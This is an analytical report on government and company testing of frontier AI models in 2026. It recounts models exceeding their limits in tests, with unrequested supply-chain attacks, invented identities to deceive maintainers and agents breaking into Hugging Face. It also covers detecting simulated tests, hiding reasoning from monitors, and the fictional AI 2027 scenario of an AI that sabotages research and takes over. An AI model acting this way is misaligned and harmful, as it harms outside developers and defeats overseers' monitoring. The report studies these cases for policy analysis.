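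Officials and OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5, Quartz (2026) reported, but the federal framework for reviewing such models was still incomplete. The two sides were working out the process as they went along, so AlgeriaTech News overstated how formal it was when it described the release as the first to pass through a formal government review.

The US centre did the testing, according to the Axios report *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that on 7 July, after further tests and meetings, the administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the restricted release. Neither the centre nor the administration published the test results.

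It is unclear whether the centre's findings changed the model or its safeguards. Officials may have granted permission because the tests went well or because OpenAI satisfied them in the meetings. The date of the wider release is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI had planned from the start to widen access within weeks.

Officials influenced who could use GPT-5.6 during those thirteen days. No legal order to OpenAI is known, so formally the administration only gave advice. But two weeks before the limited release, Lutnick had forced Anthropic's newest models offline over a similar concern, and OpenAI could reasonably expect the same if it refused. The request delayed the public release and set conditions on the early customers. That power came from Lutnick and the White House, and is not known to have been part of OpenAI's agreement with the centre.

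### OpenAI's "Critical" designation for Astra

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. On the evening of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, which it was still developing. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

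OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing the model. The announcement does not mention a government request for the pause.

OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and the model had found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could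 have used that result to argue against the designation, so its decision to apply the designation is some evidence that its framework constrained the company.

Under the designation, OpenAI could still release Astra but needed stronger safeguards, and it judged for itself when they were strong enough. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test.

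Astra's release on 3 September was staged by type of use. Ordinary users would get the model with strict cyber safeguards. A small group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced security work, followed by vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that, when asked to write code proving that a flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks with its normal safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access.

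According to the system card, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. No government body had a formal part in that decision.

### The UK institute's findings on Astra

Before Astra's release, the UK institute tested how often the model would, without being asked, launch a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The institute designed the test after AI agents acted against real outside targets during one of its own cyber evaluations in July, and based it on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. OpenAI says that two of the 19 July events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that another company's models were responsible for the rest.

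The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, in a setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response from the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone. In some runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into projects outside its task and invented identities to deceive their developers.

OpenAI published the first figures in the system card on release day. Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent) when they ruled out access more explicitly. Customers can therefore reduce the behaviour by writing such a limit into their own instructions, although one failure in 250 runs is still a lot for an agent that works all day.

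The institute published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. It found that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figure does not measure how often the public product would behave this way. The figure in the system card was much lower, at 12 per cent. The institute was still running follow-up experiments in early September, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting.

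The comparison with Sol is awkward for OpenAI because the company's own testing had the opposite result. Two days before the release, OpenAI reported a test in which a model could cheat on a hard task by attacking nearby systems without permission. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both results may be accurate, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in the institute's test as well.

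One reason for caution is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions outside their limits, but it could not yet tell how far this applied to Astra.

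The institute found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing down its reasoning, and could control what its written reasoning revealed. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring. The institute did not manage to test whether Astra would evade monitors while working as an agent, and noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

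In *Safety overview* (2026), its summary for release day, OpenAI listed seven things that readers most needed to know about Astra's safety. It acknowledged that the model had become harder to monitor, but did not mention the simulated supply-chain attacks. Socket, a software security company, criticized the launch announcement for the same omission in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI did disclose the result in the system card, but customers had to read a very long technical document to find it.

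### The American review of Astra

*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra also went through the administration's voluntary review, and that Altman praised the review on 2 September, the day before the release, when Lutnick interviewed him at a G20 meeting. Neither OpenAI nor the administration has published the findings or confirmed whether the US centre took part. The accounts in OpenAI's system card of outside tests of Astra's alignment, cyber capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks do not mention the centre.

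OpenAI promised government testing on 7 August and released Astra 27 days later, which fits the federal framework's 30-day limit. It has not published the date agencies received the model, so the test may have been much shorter.

There is no public evidence that an American or British official asked OpenAI to delay Astra or restrict its use. Officials could have asked privately, but OpenAI had objected openly to the government's request over GPT-5.6 two months earlier, so it might well have mentioned a second request.

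### The release that OpenAI stopped

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No government is known to have ordered or requested the decision.

A developer can therefore stop its own release at a late stage, even in a highly competitive market. This was the strongest action any of the parties took over these models, and OpenAI did not need outside permission to take it, nor does it need permission to reverse it.

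The fault in GPT-6.1 resembled the one the UK institute had found in GPT-6 Astra, which also went beyond its assigned task. OpenAI released Astra with the institute's result in the system card, but held back GPT-6.1 because of the company's own tests. OpenAI may have trusted its own tests more, or GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the internal results.

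### Did the government tests inform the companies' decisions?

The order of events is important evidence, because a finding can affect a decision only if it arrives first.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Before 7 April | Before 26 June | August and early September |
| Government tests | UK institute; start date not public | US centre, before 7 July | UK institute, before release; US voluntary review |
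| Release decision | 7 April, partners only | 26 June, approved partners; 9 July, public | 3 September, with advanced cyber use restricted |
| Known official request to restrict | None | Yes | None |
| Published government findings | April and May | None from the US centre | 3 September by OpenAI; 28 September by the UK institute |

One explanation is that government testers influence companies in private. They did so in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses the institutes had found. OpenAI must have known the UK institute's findings on Astra by release day, because it published them. The findings may also have led OpenAI to look harder for the same fault in GPT-6.1, although the Hugging Face incident had already given it good reason to.

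The other explanation is that the companies have already made their decisions by the time the institutes are testing. OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and the institute's follow-up experiments were still under way when the system card appeared two days later. OpenAI attributed its new protections to lessons from the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's capabilities. It did not credit the UK institute with any change to the model, though in 2025 it had described fixes prompted by the institute's work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own results were already alarming enough to justify the restriction.

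The second explanation better fits the main decisions on Mythos Preview and Astra. Nothing published suggests that either company would have chosen a different release date or group of users if the UK institute had not tested its model. Private influence on smaller matters, such as how a classifier treats a particular kind of request, is quite possible and would leave little public evidence.

Officials asked for the restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol and then decided when to lift it, so neither explanation fits that case well. The US centre's tests could inform the officials' decision as well as OpenAI's. In the other two cases, a government tester could only try to persuade the company.

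## Limits on the UK institute's early access in September 2026

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which the UK institute had not been able to test. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards, and only approved American organisations could use it. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

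### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners", as quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his staff did not have Anthropic's latest model.

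IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. That can only be true since the two began cooperating regularly, because Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without first showing it to the institute.

Anthropic has not explained its decision. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for it but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article that relays the Financial Times. Anthropic may have acted without a specific request. When the export controls ended in June, it promised to work with the US government on future releases, and it may simply have treated Mythos 5.1 like Mythos 5, which it restored only to US organisations.

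A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the limits were the start of a trend. The newspaper had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, Astra, the week before. De Zoete wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This defence is reasonable if the aim is to follow what the best models can do, since Astra was among them, but testing Astra could not reveal a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards.

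Parliament has no list showing which models have been tested and which have not. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

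### The White House request

The evidence for the American request comes from anonymous sources. Politico's report of 24 September cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

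The White House request is probably real, because sources in both governments described it and neither government denied it. Its terms are much less certain, because nobody has published its text, its date or a list of the models it covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If that is right, the White House must have made the request before that date for it to affect pre-release testing. Once the models were public, the institute could use them as any customer could, though probably not with their safeguards off.

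The senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This has some merit, because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives whoever holds it a head start, and every additional holder is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. But it is a stronger reason to withhold a model from hundreds of foreign companies than from one testing body in an allied government.

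The official also said the request applied "because they're American companies", and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access unless the policy concerned only who got access first. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of the few bodies able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute also had access to Astra before its release. US agencies may have seen all these models first, but the dates they received them are not public.

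A rule about who tests first can still prevent the UK institute from testing early. Suppose the US government applies the rule to Heron, a model that the hypothetical developer Arden plans to give to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. If US agencies receive Heron on 1 September and take the full 30 days, the UK institute can start on 1 October at the earliest, which leaves it a month before the public release. If Arden skips the partner stage and releases Heron to everyone on 1 October, the institute gets no early access.

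The British government responded that the institute "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not address the request. The report came at an awkward time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI and proposing a leading role for the institute. President Trump had dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

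### The return of access in October

The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day, saying the government had worked with Washington to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

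Narayan also said the institute was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) relays the Telegraph's account that the restored access covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI in September. Either the request was broader than Politico knew, or the Telegraph included a company that had never stopped cooperating.

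*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted 40 days.

By the minister's account, the institute can again test models before release. No public evidence shows that Anthropic later gave the institute Mythos 5.1. The reversal removed only an American objection, and a developer can still decline to share a model for its own reasons.

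Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped conversations between ministers and technology executives. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models.

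### A government outside the agreements

The UK government had signed its memoranda with companies, and the United States was not a party to any of them. Anthropic does not appear to have broken its memorandum, which is not legally binding and has no clause on early access. Even a firmer promise might not have helped much, because the company also had to consider what its home government wanted.

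A binding contract might have helped the UK institute if US officials only asked Anthropic to wait, because the company could have replied that it already owed the UK access. It would not have helped against another export directive, which Anthropic would have had to obey regardless of the contract. As worded, Lutnick's June directive had already covered the institute's non-American staff.

The September request has no known legal basis. Executive Order 14409 lets developers and the government choose early recipients together, but its review framework gives officials no power to exclude a recipient. The White House could still expect cooperation. Meta had put off signing an agreement with the US centre without any known penalty, but Anthropic had lost its two newest models for more than two weeks in June. The UK had no comparable sanction. The National Cyber Director's office could therefore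 delay the UK institute's test of a model, although the institute could not delay the model's release.

American testers could have made up for some of the loss by sharing their results. The two institutes had exchanged findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. There is no public record of them doing so for Mythos 5.1. Even with shared results, British staff could not have investigated a risk that the Americans had ignored, or checked whether the American findings were right.

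### The British argument over a legal duty

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could end the institute's reliance on companies' goodwill. Before September, ministers could argue that this goodwill was sufficient. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, Narayan said that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. But according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he noted that the institute already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Within two months, Anthropic had a more advanced model that the institute did not receive before deployment.

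According to Westminster Brief, Narayan also told the Commons in May that the government relied on the institute's expertise, a growing industry of firms that check AI products, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Under that approach, a financial regulator can control how a bank uses a model, but it does not see the model before the bank does and has little influence over a model that acts outside any regulated business.

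The institute's own tests soon gave supporters of legislation an example. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 cyber tests in which agents had access to the live internet. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and used them to try to persuade one to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm from any of the incidents. The institute had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, so the results do not show how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

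These tests support a legal duty less directly than they might seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI had already released both models, so the institute could have found the problem without early access. However, it needed the companies' permission to test without the classifiers, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A duty to provide a standard login before launch would therefore have achieved little. It would be more useful to require companies to supply models with reduced safeguards, both before and after release.

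The imbalance between Mythos 5 and Sol also weakens de Zoete's argument that testing a range of models is enough. The comparison is rough without the number of runs for each model, but it suggests that one developer's model can be a poor guide to another's.

Opponents of compulsory testing could also cite the July incidents. Developers might reasonably object to a law that made them hand over dangerous models to a body whose own tests had let agents contact real people. But the developers' record is no better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that same month, and in August Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited an outside service during testing by the security company Irregular.

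Anthropic and the institute also disagreed about what later tests had shown. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that by October both had found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was better training, and the other was that the models had recognised the evaluation. If the models did recognise it, test results could be misleadingly good even if a law guaranteed that every model was tested.

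On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, a much broader proposal than a duty to submit models for testing. A short law could create a testing duty and leave other rules unchanged, while a single regulator would need powers over many uses of AI and would probably take years to set up.

The government chose to strengthen the defences of potential targets of attacks. According to Butcher, in October it planned amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. This duty would apply to organisations such as hospitals and water companies, and would not require developers to give anyone early access to their models.

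The government had come to see the danger as much more serious by 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee. The institute had written to him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wanted the G20 countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He asked the companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not mention a duty to submit models.

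Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on subjects such as tracing what agents have done. This would keep the institute useful if companies withheld their models again, but it would not replace what the institute learns from an unreleased model. They accept that expanding the institute's mandate in this way would need a political decision.

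### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the kind of legal power that Britain lacks, although most of it concerns models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. These rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including companies based in the United States.

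The Act has stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting rule. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model while the developer is still training it.

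The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not give it enough information to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a company that ignores these demands, which the Act calls "requests", up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Arden had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

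On the five levels of decision power, the Commission can therefore set conditions and forbid, at least within the EU, while the UK institute can only receive information and advise, and only when a company cooperates. But the institute often sees models earlier than the Commission does. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it does not require every developer to give the Commission a model to test before launch.

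European law also cannot make a company supply a model. When Lutnick's directive took Fable 5 offline in June, the Commission could only warn that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, as Minval Politika reported. Its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, but they would have made no difference, because a power to withdraw a dangerous model does not give a regulator access to one that nobody offers in its territory.

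### What a British statute could reach

A UK statute could follow the European approach and add an earlier deadline. Parliament might, for example, bar developers from offering a frontier model to British customers until the institute had tested it for 30 days. A foreign company would then have to cooperate or give up its British sales. The table applies such a law to Arden, which is based in the United States.

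| Situation | Voluntary testing | Testing as a condition of UK sales |
|---|---|---|
| Arden wants to sell Heron in the UK and Washington does not object | Arden may refuse to share it | Arden must share it or delay the UK launch |
| Washington asks Arden to wait for a US review | Arden may agree and still launch in the UK on time | Arden must refuse Washington's request or delay the UK launch |
| Washington requires an export licence and refuses to grant one | Arden cannot lawfully share Heron | Arden cannot lawfully share Heron or launch it in the UK |
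| Arden offers Heron only to US organisations | Arden may refuse to share it | The law does not apply |

The law would help most when Washington has only made a request. Arden could say that British law requires it to share Heron, and the White House would then have to decide whether to issue a formal order. An order would be more public than a private request and would need a legal basis, which Congress or a court could examine.

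But the law would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because it would only have set a condition on UK sales and Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. Parliament could instead require any developer with a British business to submit all its frontier models, including those it did not sell in the UK. This would cover Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic sells other models in Britain, but it would be much harder to enforce if the US government ordered the company not to comply. British authorities can more easily enforce rules against Google DeepMind because it has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

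Even the narrower law would carry risks for Britain. The UK is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by launching there late or not at all. British hospitals and companies would then lack tools that their foreign competitors, and perhaps their attackers, already had. The US government might also retaliate. The US centre's official mission includes guarding American companies against foreign rules it considers burdensome.

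Under a compulsory system, a company might also share only what the law required and withhold safeguard prototypes and lists of known weaknesses of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025. Parliament could reduce this risk by setting a minimum and leaving room for voluntary work beyond it. The law would need to specify whether the institute gets only the underlying model or also the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent, a question eWeek raised in August. It would also need to specify how long the institute has the model, which safeguards the company must remove, and what the institute may publish.

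Britain would need a commitment from Washington to get access to a model that the US government wants to keep in the United States. The two governments could agree that the institute may receive American models at the same time as US agencies, or within a fixed number of days afterwards. Neither government has published such an agreement. Narayan attributed the restored access to conversations. The same administration could make a new request after another incident, and so could a later one.

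## Whether the arrangements resemble joint oversight committees

No government has publicly described what a joint oversight committee for frontier AI would do day to day. The most detailed description comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 about an invented American company called OpenBrain.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

In October 2027 of the story, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The White House is frightened of the system and of how powerful OpenBrain has become. The two sides amend OpenBrain's existing government contract to create an Oversight Committee, a "joint management committee" on which several government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest.

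The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 inside the company. Worried researchers brief the members on the case for stopping. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise is added to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

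The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The successor controls what evidence reaches the committee, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down.

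In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee grows to five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document setting out the AI's goals and principles. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest. *AI 2027* favors the vote to slow down but does not recommend this ending as a plan. The superintelligence ends up obeying the committee, which gives a few unelected people power over humanity's future.

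Real testing agreements cover a narrower subject, because their published terms concern models before and after public release, while the oversight committee in *AI 2027* votes on a system that the public has never used. In the same scenario, OpenBrain had promised the UK institute access before deployment but defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute never learned about its most advanced systems.

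### Three real arrangements compared

The table applies the six features of a joint oversight committee to the fictional committee and three real arrangements.

| Feature | *AI 2027* committee | Testing agreements | TRAINS Taskforce | Choice of trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members from both sides with authority to commit them | Yes | No, mainly evaluators and company staff | No, government only | Possibly; participants not public |
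| Regular meetings | Standing body, no schedule given | Contact during tests | Regular feedback, no published schedule | As models arise |
| Defined remit | Use of the company's most advanced AI | Testing and research, with loose limits on which models | National security testing | Early access to covered frontier models |
| Decision rule | Apparently a majority vote | None known | None known | None in the executive order |
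| Decisions bind the company | Apparently, through the contract | None known | No | No, under the order |
| Record open to a legislature or auditor | None mentioned | Some test reports, none of joint decisions | None known | None known |

The fictional committee has most of the features but no public record. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President refers vaguely to a group of experts. A body can therefore have great power over a company and still escape outside scrutiny.

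Contact under these agreements can be close. In 2025, OpenAI and the UK institute met about once a week to work on attacks and repairs. The participants could agree on which prototype to test next, but OpenAI's leaders decided when to release the model. Meeting more often would not give the participants authority over the release.

NIST describes the TRAINS Taskforce as interagency, and no company leaders are known to sit on it. Adding them would make its membership more like that of a joint oversight committee, but the taskforce would still not decide whether models are released.

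**Trusted partners.** This is the hardest case, because officials and a developer do make a choice together.

Under the White House order, however, the developer can choose whether to take part in this. Suppose a developer called Arden agrees with officials on thirty partners for its model Heron but disagrees with them about ten more. A committee could vote on the ten, and Arden would have to accept the result. Under the order, Arden decides which of the ten, if any, receive Heron, and officials can only try to change its mind.

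The choice also covers only who receives the model first. Officials who had spent a week with Arden choosing hospitals would have no say over whether Heron was safe enough for those hospitals to use. Choosing partners is therefore a form of joint decision-making, but it gives officials no authority over the company or the release.

The review framework could contain a voting rule, but no public version is known, even though advocacy groups called for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Under the June request over GPT-5.6 Sol, the administration approved the model's first customers, which suggests that officials can have more influence than the order gives them. But OpenAI accepted this reluctantly, and the arrangement had no known procedure for settling disagreements.

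### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both governments, did not sign it.

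The text is one page long. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee may be the most powerful part of the Accord, because a company's directors can normally overrule its managers, and a committee with the board's backing could stop a release. But the Accord provides for no government members, and the published description of the committee's duties does not mention releases. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce common rules, but no government official has a stated role in them.

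The external auditor is independent in a limited sense. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. One company's auditor might spend months on the risk of a model escaping its sandbox while another's spends a week checking paperwork, and both companies could say they had kept their promise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance services, so stricter rules for auditors might well benefit it, but her question is fair.

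The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the administration had changed direction since June. Its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasted the executive order, under which the government examines models before release, with the Accord, which relies on companies to police themselves. The Accord did not end the government's review, but it placed the new responsibility for following up bad findings inside the companies.

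The Associated Press reported that, by early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance. OpenAI later presented its agreements with outside assessors as part of carrying out the Accord. It is unclear what an auditor could do if a company ignored its findings, or whether the six companies have begun meeting. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no known date for doing so.

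### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term.

The Force's vice chairs are Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, federal personnel office head Scott Kupor, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. The outside participants include venture capitalist David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice.

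Some of these people know the technology industry well. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. But none of the named participants is known to represent a frontier developer, and a former investor cannot make commitments for OpenAI or Google. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is due to consult AI companies, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

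The Force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to the Journal, its charter also covers how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and how it could respond better under its existing powers. Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave industry with the main role in managing risks. No known part of the charter gives the Force a vote on whether a model is released.

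The Force's members could still be influential because of their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into AI companies, and the Pentagon is a major customer. If the members agreed that a release was too dangerous, they could coordinate pressure from several parts of government. However, each agency would have to use its own powers, and the developer would have no vote. The Force would therefore help the government agree on its own position rather than decide jointly with a company.

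By November, the White House said Trump had formally established the Force. If the 120 days began with his announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The administration could then extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to an agency. Clayton expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", which could mean anything from an incident hotline to a permanent committee. It is unclear whether the Force will examine individual models, or how it will work with the US centre, whose staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office.

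*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to meet at least once every three months. The committee studies advanced AI, the resources the department will need, and the threat from adversaries' systems. Like an oversight committee, it meets regularly and has a defined remit, but it works on defence planning and has no known role in deciding what companies release.

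### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the evaluation. The choice raised a conflict of interest. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

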